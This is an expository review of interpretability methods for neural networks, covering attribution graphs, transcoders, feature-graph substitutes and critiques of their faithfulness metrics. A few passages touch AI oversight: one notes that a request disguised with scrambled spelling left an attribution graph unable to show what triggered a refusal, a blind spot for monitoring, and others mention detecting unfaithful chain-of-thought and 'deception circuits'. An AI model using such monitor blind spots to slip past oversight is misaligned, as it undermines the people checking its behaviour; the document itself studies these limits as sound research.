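The circuit they interpreted in detail, for sentences like the one about the athlete, has 86 nodes. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number there. This is a sensible account of how a model might handle the grammar, but as Shi and colleagues also point out, the circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. That is well below what the averages suggest for a circuit of its size. About four-fifths of the model's performance comes from parts outside the circuit.

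### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a biased classifier. They trained it on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but the training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. In a procedure they call SHIFT, they inspected each feature, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero.

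They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
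| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This experiment is good evidence about the nodes, but it did not use the edges. People chose which features to remove by their apparent meanings, without any balanced data, and the classifier changed as expected from those meanings. Marks and colleagues also stress that human judgement did as well as a selection based on balanced data. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two sets of 55 features out of 67 must share at least 43, and two random sets share 45 on average. Removing 55 features at random would show how much the judgement contributed.

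### Transcoders and the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity at one point, but not the computation that leads to the next point. Between two sets of features there is often a feed-forward block, whose neurons mix their inputs non-linearly. A transcoder replaces that block. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, it learns to read the block's input, activate a few features and predict the block's output from them.

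Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the block in layer l is

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽¹→ˡ⁾a⁽¹⁾ + W⁽²→ˡ⁾a⁽²⁾ + … + W⁽ˡ→ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁾

where a⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ holds the weights with which they write to layer l. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, only 88 and 235 of these features were active per token.

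The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward blocks. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

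A model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answer to a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on each of the others. They also freeze the numbers by which the model divides its activity to keep it at a standard scale.
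2. At every token position and layer, they add an error node with the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, even for a transcoder with random weights, because they add the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction. If the real output at some point is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node adds 3, and if the transcoder predicts 0, the error node adds 10.

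### From a prompt to a graph

The graph of this local model is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Once attention is frozen and the transcoder has replaced the feed-forward blocks, the path between any two features is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t therefore has a simple weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

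Here a(s) is the activation of the source s, and w(s→t) is how much the input to the target t rises per unit of a(s), summed over all direct paths from s to t. Influence that passes through other features appears as a path of several edges.

Suppose "Texas" receives an edge of 2 from "Dallas" (activation 4, weight 0.5), an edge of 1 from "state" and an edge of 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 3.5, and without "Dallas" it would be 1.5. In the local replacement model, this arithmetic holds for changes of any size, as long as "Texas" stays above its activation threshold. The original model still has its feed-forward neurons and may respond differently.

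Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them, and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influences are

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

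If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas" and 0.1 of the input to "say Austin", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", then the total influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. Pruning the nodes with little influence on the output typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained. Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other out both count as influential.

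In the last step, researchers manually label the features and merge similar ones into "supernodes". On a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but the acronym depended only on the word starting with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Larger transcoders can make the problem worse by splitting concepts more finely. When the team collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

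Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels unusually well in arithmetic, because they could see each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. In one case, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect labels to be even less reliable on topics such as refusing harmful requests, where no such check exists.

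The published diagrams show only some of the nodes that survive pruning. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether the nodes shown are sufficient for the output, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as ones that indicate a maths problem.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

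The graph contains both a two-step path, in which "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer that bypasses "Texas". A separate path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself, inhibiting one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". With "say a capital" inhibited, Haiku no longer answered with any capital.

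The researchers next ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku output "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The swap goes further than the tests on image classifiers, because it replaces the middle step of a trail and predicts the new answer. A network that relied only on the shortcut and ignored its own representation of the state would have kept answering "Austin". However, the swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the state. Suppose that a toy model computes

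Austin = 3 × Dallas + Texas
Sacramento = 3 × Oakland + California

and that "Dallas" and "Texas" are both 1 on the Dallas prompt. Three-quarters of the score for Austin then comes from the shortcut. Setting Texas to 0 and California to its natural value of 1 leaves Austin ahead by 3 to 1. But setting Texas to −1 and California to 3 gives Sacramento a lead of 3 to 2. The strength of the intervention therefore matters, and a swap at natural strength is better evidence than one that needs a large push. Lindsey and colleagues note that some of their swaps needed larger injections, namely those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state. Negative settings also put the model in an unnatural state, since these features are never negative in normal operation.

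In another example, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the position of an intervention mattered. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the last word of the second line changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

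The graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the result. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, changing the last digit but not the tens digit. Adding 9 to itself would give that 8. But when they suppressed the features for a second number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. These results support the separation between the two paths better than they support any exact account of how the last digit is computed.

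### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed. In these experiments, the researchers hold the feed-forward outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run freely only after it. Direct effects on features before that layer must therefore match the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues call these matches trivial. They place the most weight on changes in the model's answer, such as the change to "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention frozen during the interventions, so their results leave out any effect the interventions would have had on where the model attends.

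In broader tests across pairs of features, they found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first affected the second in the underlying model. A feature's influence also predicted the effect of ablating it on the output better than its activation or its direct edges alone did. This is considerably more evidence for a graph's edges than any of the image-classifier studies provide. Many individual edges could still be wrong, however, and the tests used features that the method itself selected.

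In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees between them. Over more layers, the differences compounded, and the predicted size of the effects became badly wrong. Larger transcoders reproduced the model's activity more accurately, but their predictions were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. More accurate imitation evidently doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism. The prediction errors most affect the long trails, which are the most interesting part of a graph.

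### What attention and error nodes hide

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as a biased sample of successes, which shows that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

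Frozen attention is one reason for the failures. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because the word before it was "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

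Error nodes hide other parts of the computation, because they have no incoming edges and every trail that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues' "replacement score" is the share of influence on the output that leads back through features to the prompt's tokens. For one sample prompt, with the 18-layer model's largest transcoder, the score was 0.61, so the other 39% came from error nodes. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such graphs to monitor a model, since disguised requests are common in attempts to get around safeguards.

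By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, even when an explanation depends on them. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer about someone, one needs to know why those features were off.

The cross-layer design can remove steps from the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide steps the model takes.

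*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose mechanism is known. The transcoders produced the right outputs but misrepresented the mechanism, replacing chains of several steps with sums of single steps. The penalty on active features helps to explain this. If one unit always triggers a second, which always triggers a third, three features could represent the chain, but a single feature that writes to all three layers predicts the same outputs with a smaller penalty.

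This error removes intermediate steps but doesn't invent them, so in the Dallas example it is unlikely to have produced the path through Texas. It would, however, produce a direct path like the one from "Dallas" to "say Austin". The evidence for the two-step path is therefore stronger than the evidence for the shortcut.

### Replications and uses

Anthropic has released tools for tracing circuits in open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, used attribution graphs to replicate and extend the original work. The two-step circuit in the Dallas example does not appear to be unique to Haiku. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found a very similar one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again by interpreting the graph manually.

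Several newer methods try to automate that interpretation. *ADAG* records which inputs affect each node and which outputs the node affects, sorts the nodes into 64 groups, and has a language model describe each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts from the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, with a transcoder of about 2.5 million features. A language model writes four or five variants of the prompt that keep its structure but name different places, and the features' responses to these variants help determine each feature's role. A feature that responds to "Dallas" but not to "Oakland" probably doesn't stand for cities in general. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also argues for using language models for the labelling.

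Automatic labels make it easier to produce a readable graph, but they don't make the graph more faithful to the model. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that explains circuit graphs in plain language and checks the explanations against the data behind the graph. On the benchmark prompts, the circuit explanations passed every check, while 59 of 68 claims about saliency passed in another part of the tool. The circuit checks test whether the text matches the graph, so an explanation can repeat the graph's errors about the model and still pass.

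*DifFRACT* (2026) tests the replacement model itself more strictly, in an image generator called FLUX.1[schnell]. It replaces all 32 of the generator's feed-forward blocks with transcoders and uses no error nodes to correct the result. On 512 prompts, the altered generator produced what the paper calls qualitatively the same images, though not identical ones. *DifFRACT* concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The test does rule out the possibility that the similarity depends mostly on error nodes. But different mechanisms can produce similar images, so the test can't replace interventions on individual features.

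Other researchers have applied the graphs to new problems. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that processes images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) examines the reasoning that models write out before answering, which may not reflect how they reach the answer. It traces selected words in each sentence of the reasoning and looks for mismatches between the resulting graphs and the text. A mismatch could mean the text is misleading, but it could also come from transcoder errors. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it experimented with attribution graphs as a practical tool for assessing the model's alignment.

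### Graphs of broad and specific features

Some feature graphs look similar but represent something different. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder and a graph of its features together. Earlier methods of this kind arranged features in a tree, where each feature has at most one parent. Their "mixed topology" lets a feature have no parents, one or several.

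A parent set must pass three main tests. The parents must usually be active whenever the child is. Their combined contribution to the reconstructed activity must resemble the child's. And the child must add something to the reconstruction that the parents don't already provide. The second test uses the score

1 − (average of ‖child − sum of parents‖²) / (average of ‖child‖²)

taken over cases in which the child is active. If the child contributes (2, 2) and two parents contribute (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), the score is 1 − 0.25/8, or about 0.97. With the first parent alone, it is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, so the pair is the better explanation.

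In one published example, the child is a feature for appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and the parties in a case. All three parents were active in 442 of the 484 places where the child was active. The child was active in 442 of the 448 places where all three parents were, but in at most 38% of the places where any given parent was.

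These edges represent relations of meaning, from broad concepts to specific ones, rather than steps in a computation. The autoencoder calculates all the features in the graph at once from the same activity, which for the main results is in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Suppressing "appeal" there could change later layers, but not the layer 13 activity from which the autoencoder has already calculated "appellant". The longest path in the graph has eight edges, which connect nine levels of specificity within a single layer, not successive steps of an inference.

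The graph maps meaning fairly well. The method recovered the correct parents for all 24 features in an artificial dataset with known relations. In Gemma, about 65% of the features had no relations. In a sample of the relations the method did find there, 70% passed three checks: they held on new data, the child added something to its parents, and another language model rated them meaningful. The best alternative reached 51%. The graph might help with the grouping that Ameisen and colleagues do by hand, since features that share parents would be natural candidates for a supernode.

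Shen and colleagues also intervened, but on single features. For each letter, they found the feature that best indicated that a word starts with that letter, then either added or removed it. Removing it changed the model's score for the letter by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for features from an ordinary autoencoder. Adding it changed the score by 4.79, compared with 4.22. Random directions of the same size and unrelated features changed the score by at most 0.14. The features clearly influence the output, but the experiment doesn't test whether one feature influences another.

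## Interventions on a substitute for the model

Shen and colleagues added and removed features inside Gemma. Other researchers fit a second model to the network and intervene on that instead. The second model may be a set of equations, an image generator or a small network that works on a graph. It is easier to read than the original, and its designers can build it out of nodes and arrows. But intervening on it shows how the second model responds, and the result applies to the original only as far as the second model imitates it accurately.

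Accuracy on ordinary inputs isn't enough. The toy truck classifier computes y = 2 × wheel. Someone who knows only its ten photographs could fit the substitute

ŷ = 0.4 + 1.6 × road

which gives 2 for all nine trucks and 0.4 for the boat, exactly as the network does. On a truck photograph, the two then respond to interventions like this:

| Intervention | Network | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
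| Road set to 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Wheel set to 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the substitute's score is within ε of the network's both before and after an intervention, its estimate of the effect is off by at most 2ε. Researchers usually measure only the error before the intervention. Here that error is 0, but the error after setting road to 0 is 1.6. A single photograph of a truck in a muddy field would reveal this second error, while more photographs of the same kind as before would not.

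*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Two functions can fit the same observations and still have different slopes in a direction that the data don't cover. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps.

Experiments also provide evidence that imitations fail on unfamiliar data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes simplified copies of trained models, made for example by keeping only the few strongest directions in the activity that controls attention. The copies behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but diverged on new kinds, such as programming languages absent from training. They often did worse than the originals there, so testing the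 copies underestimates how well the originals generalise. An intervention usually puts a model in an unfamiliar state, so similar gaps between copy and original are likely when intervening.

A substitute may contain circuits that the original lacks, or lack circuits that the original has. Barez and colleagues warn of the first error, and they ask whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a substitute could claim that the original is safe. Attribution graphs also start from a substitute, the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues, but in that work the researchers repeated their main interventions on the original.

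### A graph network that imitates a classifier

In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (2021), Ge, Xiao and colleagues built substitutes for two ImageNet classifiers, Xception and GoogLeNet. For each class, they cut away the image backgrounds with Grad-CAM, then used ACE to find a few important concepts. The concepts for "fire engine" were the engine grill, bumper, wheel and ladder.

To explain a new photograph, the method cuts it into patches, runs each patch through the classifier and compares the resulting activity with each concept's average. The paper says that a patch matches a concept if its distance from the average is larger than a threshold, but "larger" is presumably an error for "smaller". The matched patches become the nodes of a "structural concept graph". Arrows run both ways between every pair of nodes, so the graph has loops. Each arrow has a trainable weight and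 records the positions of the two patches.

A graph network then turns these graphs into class scores. Each node holds a list of numbers f, which the network updates from the other nodes. Leaving out the positions, the update is

new fᵢ = W₁fᵢ + the sum over other nodes j of eⱼᵢW₂fⱼ

where eⱼᵢ is the weight of the arrow from j to i for the class in question, and W₁ and W₂ are the same for all nodes. Training minimises the difference between the graph network's normalised scores and the classifier's:

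loss = ‖σ(graph network) − σ(classifier)‖₁

According to an appendix to *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, the training used 400 images per class, with another 900 for testing. Ge and colleagues also hid one of the detected concepts at random in the training images. This was a useful precaution because the graph network had to learn how the classifier responds when part of a photograph is missing, though not how it responds to changes in its internal layers.

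The arrows therefore describe the graph network. For fire engines, the outgoing weights of the four concepts add up to 1.115, 1.124, 0.715 and 1.04, and Ge and colleagues conclude that the first two pass on the most information and are the most discriminating. But the graph network is trained only to give the same answers as Xception. Xception might evaluate the grill and the ladder separately and add up the evidence at the end, while the graph network reaches the same answer by passing messages between the two concepts.

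### Checking the imitation against Xception

Ge and colleagues went back to the original classifier, Xception. They took 119 photographs that it had misclassified and used the graph network to find a concept that counted against the correct class. In one case, Xception had classified a fire engine as an ambulance, and the graph network identified the wheels as the concept. The researchers replaced the patch showing the concept with a better example from another photograph of the correct class, then ran the edited photograph through Xception.

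| Edit | Photographs still misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Flawed concept replaced with random patches | 117 |
| Good concept replaced with another good one | 115 |
| Flawed concept replaced with a good one | 5 |

The graph network evidently found edits that affect Xception's predictions. Ge and colleagues also conclude that it correctly diagnosed the cause of the errors, but this is less certain. The random patches also removed the flawed concept but corrected only two photographs, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the new patch. Pasting the same piece of fire engine over an unimportant part of the picture would show whether the graph network's choice of which part to replace mattered.

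In another edit, Ge and colleagues moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky. The contributions of the three arrows between the wheels and the other concepts went from positive (between 0.49 and 0.62) to negative (between −0.34 and −0.10), but the probability of "fire engine" fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. A reader who saw the arrows change sign would probably have expected a larger drop.

Ge and colleagues also tested a diagnosis by retraining. They trained a ResNet18 on toy buses, tanks and military vehicles, showing each type in only one pose, and it reached 50% accuracy on a test set with all three poses. They then fitted a graph network to this classifier and used it to trace most of the errors to the spatial relationships between concepts. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses to the training data raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose left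 it at 50%. The diagnosis was right, but they had built the bias into the training data and could have predicted this result without a graph.

### GLANCE and its image generator

Kori, the first author of the work on the graph of two medical-imaging networks, switched two years later to a substitute that generates images. *GLANCE* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) starts from the list of numbers that a classifier computes just before its final layer. Added networks convert this list into a new one, l, whose entries are called latent features, and a generator draws an image from l. Training rewards the generator for rebuilding the original image and for getting the same answer from the classifier. It also forces a few latent features to match known labels, such as the thickness of a pen stroke.

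To find the edges, GLANCE changes one latent feature at a time:

1. Compute l for an image.
2. Set feature i to +1 or −1 and let the generator draw the altered image.
3. Run the altered image through the classifier's feature layers and the added networks, and read off the new values, l̂.

The weight of the edge from i to j is the average over many images of

(l̂ⱼ − lⱼ) / (l̂ᵢ − lᵢ)

If raising thickness by 1 raises intensity by 0.4, the weight from thickness to intensity is 0.4. GLANCE draws an edge if the weight exceeds a threshold. If it finds a loop, it uses the weights to choose the main direction.

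With this rule alone, GLANCE would also draw edges for indirect effects. Suppose setting thickness to 1 raises width to 0.5 and intensity to 0.3. To test whether thickness affects intensity only through width, GLANCE sets width to 0.5 directly. If intensity is again close to 0.3, width accounts for the whole effect, and GLANCE removes the edge from thickness to intensity. If intensity reaches only 0.1, GLANCE keeps the edge.

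The step can miss indirect effects that take two routes. If thickness raises intensity by 0.15 through width and by 0.15 through slant, neither width nor slant alone reproduces the full 0.3, so the step keeps the edge from thickness to intensity even though thickness has no direct influence on intensity.

The experimenter changes only the generator's input, and the classifier's feature layers, which are left unchanged, process each generated image. If thick digits were always bright in the training data, a generator set to thicken a digit might brighten it too, and the classifier's features would correctly register both changes. The resulting edge between thickness and brightness would describe how the generator draws digits. Kori, Glocker and Toni accept something close to this reading, since they call the graph the process that generates the data, as the classifier perceives it. Its arrows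 connect properties of images, not the steps the classifier takes to reach an answer.

### Known edges, but whose?

Kori, Glocker and Toni tested the graphs on Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with adjustable properties. They made four versions in which some properties determined others. Their correctness index is

(correct edges − wrong edges) / (true edges)

averaged over repeated runs. If there are four true edges and a method finds three of them plus one that is reversed, it scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. They compared GLANCE with two standard methods that infer causes from observed data:

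| Known edges in the data | LiNGAM-based | GES-based | GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness → intensity | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| Intensity → thickness | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| Thickness → slant | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Four properties, with longer chains | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

These are good results for recovering how the images were made, but they provide little evidence about the classifier, because nobody knows which of its internal features influence which others. A classifier could measure thickness and intensity separately, without either influencing the other. A graph without an edge between them would then be right about the classifier but score lower on this test. Kori, Glocker and Toni criticise other generator-based methods for being more faithful to the dataset than to the classifier. One way to check GLANCE for the same problem would be to train two classifiers that use different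 properties of the same images and see whether their graphs differ.

GLANCE also scores the importance of each latent feature for a single image, and the paper's "faithfulness index" applies to these scores. The index is the normalised mutual information between the latent features and the explanations:

I(latent features; explanations) / √(H(latent features) × H(explanations))

H measures how much each quantity varies. GLANCE scores 0.97. Among methods that assign importance to parts of the input, DeepLIFT scores 0.92, DeepSHAP scores 0.67, and LIME and Grad-CAM both score 0.22. GLANCE has a built-in advantage because it calculates its explanations directly from the substitute's latent features. An explanation that only copied those features would score a perfect 1 without showing how the classifier uses any of them.

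The derivation of the index starts with interventions but replaces each do(...) with an ordinary conditional probability. The resulting index measures association and doesn't compare the explanations with what happens when someone changes the classifier.

One part of GLANCE does test the classifier's answers. Kori, Glocker and Toni took a network that sorts faces by gender, changed "smile" in the generated face, and measured how the network's confidence shifted. This is a real intervention on the input if the generator changes the smile and little else. They report that high-quality altered faces were difficult to generate.

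### A linear graph of GPT-2's features

The substitute can be much simpler than an image generator. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) used a set of linear equations. They ran GPT-2 Medium, an older language model with 24 layers, on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. They averaged the activity at layer 12 over all the tokens in each question, then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. The autoencoder has 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active for each question.

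They kept the 64 features that were active most often. C is a table of these features' values, with one row per question and one column per feature. They then looked for a table of edge weights W such that each feature is approximately a weighted sum of others:

C ≈ CW

The fit minimises

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

The second term favours graphs with few edges, and h(W) is zero only if the graph has no loops. The three resulting graphs each have between 226 and 260 edges. The StrategyQA graph has prominent hubs, while the LogiQA graph looks more like a chain, which Meherab and colleagues link to step-by-step deduction.

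Like the graph by Shen and colleagues, this one can't show the order of the model's steps, because all its features come from the same layer. Averaging over tokens also discards the order in which the features appeared. The LogiQA chain needs particular caution. The paper's histogram shows prompt lengths near zero for that dataset, which the paper attributes to its separate context fields. If GPT-2 received only these prompts, it had little to deduce from.

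Even the direction of an edge can depend on the features' units. Suppose that feature B is always twice feature A. An edge from A to B with a weight of 2 predicts B perfectly and leaves A unexplained, for an error of A². An edge from B to A with a weight of 0.5 leaves B unexplained, for an error of B² = 4A². The fit will prefer A → B. If B were always half of A, it would prefer B → A. (This ignores the penalties, which are small when there are many examples.)

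### The Causal Fidelity Score

To test the graph, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero and measured the change in its neighbours. For a feature i, the neighbours Dᵢ are the features j for which Wᵢⱼ is above 0.01. The effect of ablating i is

Δᵢ = the average over j in Dᵢ of ‖[CW]ⱼ with cᵢ = 0, minus the original [CW]ⱼ‖₁

Everything in this formula comes from the fitted equations. For one question, the predicted value of feature j is c₁W₁ⱼ + c₂W₂ⱼ + …, and setting cᵢ to zero removes only the term cᵢWᵢⱼ. Adding up the changes over all questions gives

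Δᵢ = (total activity of i) × (average weight of i's outgoing edges)

A feature with a total activity of 50 and two outgoing edges of 0.2 and 0.4 has an effect of 50 × 0.3 = 15, where 0.3 is the mean of the two edges. GPT-2 supplies the activity in C at the start, and every "intervention" is then computed without it. If W misrepresents GPT-2, the ablation will repeat the error.

The Causal Fidelity Score compares 20 central features, chosen for their many outgoing edges, with 20 random ones:

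CFS = the average over 20 pairs of min(Δ_central / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10)

The floor of 0.001 prevents division by zero, and the cap of 10 limits the influence of extreme ratios. Averaged over the three benchmarks and five random seeds, the learned graph scores 5.65, compared with 1.03 for choosing features at random, 3.38 for choosing those that vary most, and 2.48 for choosing the most active.

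A graph can reach such a score even if its central features are no stronger than the others. Suppose every feature with outgoing edges has an effect of exactly 15, and half of all features have no outgoing edges. The central features all have edges by definition. The random ones fall into two groups:

| Random feature | Its effect | Ratio | Ratio after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has outgoing edges | 15 | 15/15 = 1 | 1 |
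| Has none | 0, raised to 0.001 | 15/0.001 = 15,000 | 10 |

The score is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. It shows only that the central features have edges and that half of the random features have none.

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap for this reason, and that most randomly drawn features have no outgoing edges. If 55% had none, those features alone would contribute 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 to the score. The remaining 45% would then need an average ratio of only about 0.34 to bring the score to 5.65, so the central features would be weaker than the other connected ones.

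The random baseline is also puzzling. In the invented example, a random feature has edges half of the time, with an average ratio of 5.5, and otherwise has a ratio of 0, so a random choice should score 2.75. The paper reports the same baseline, 1.032 ± 0.034, for all three benchmarks and says that it is near 1 "by construction". If 2.75 were the right baseline, choosing the most active features would be no better than chance.

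The same effect may explain why allowing loops in the graph lowered the score to 4.2 in another of the paper's experiments. A graph without loops always has at least one feature with no outgoing edges. Allowing loops removes that guarantee, so it could lower the score just by giving more of the random features an outgoing edge. Meherab and colleagues instead conclude from the drop that the ban on loops helps to recover a plausible causal order.

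Meherab and colleagues read 5.65 as a conservative lower bound, because the floor and the cap can only reduce a ratio. The arithmetic is correct, but without the floor, a comparison with a feature that has no edges would mean dividing by zero, and a lower bound on an undefined quantity doesn't tell us how much influence the central features have. Meherab and colleagues also suggest a better version of the score, which would draw the random features only from those with outgoing edges. In the invented example, this lowers the score from 5.5 to 1.

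They state several other limits. The equations are linear, though GPT-2's computation isn't, and the features come from a single layer of a single model. The rule for picking the most variable features only lightly adapts ROME, an established tracing method that runs the model on corrupted inputs. They advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence, not a complete explanation.

### From fitted equations back to the model

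*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) judges such graphs by prediction, checking how well a concept's parents in the graph predict its value compared with other sets of concepts that leave out at least one parent. This is a fair test of whether the graph summarises the data, but good prediction doesn't establish influence, as the truck photographs showed.

Ablating autoencoder features in the language model itself is not difficult. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this on LogiQA, one of the benchmarks that Meherab and colleagues used. It studies whether the reasoning that a model writes out matches how it reaches its answer, and it looks for features that are active both with and without the written reasoning. It then subtracts those features from the model's activity r:

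r′ = r − (the sum of aᵢdᵢ over the shared features)

Here aᵢ is a feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The rest of the model runs on r′, and the measure is the drop in the answer's probability. If the model doesn't use the features to produce the answer, the probability barely changes, however important they appear in a graph.

The same subtraction would properly test causal concept graphs. An experimenter could remove a central feature at layer 12 of GPT-2, separately remove an equally active feature with few edges, and compare how much the answer changes in each case. Testing the edges would require features from at least two layers, so that an earlier feature could influence a later one.

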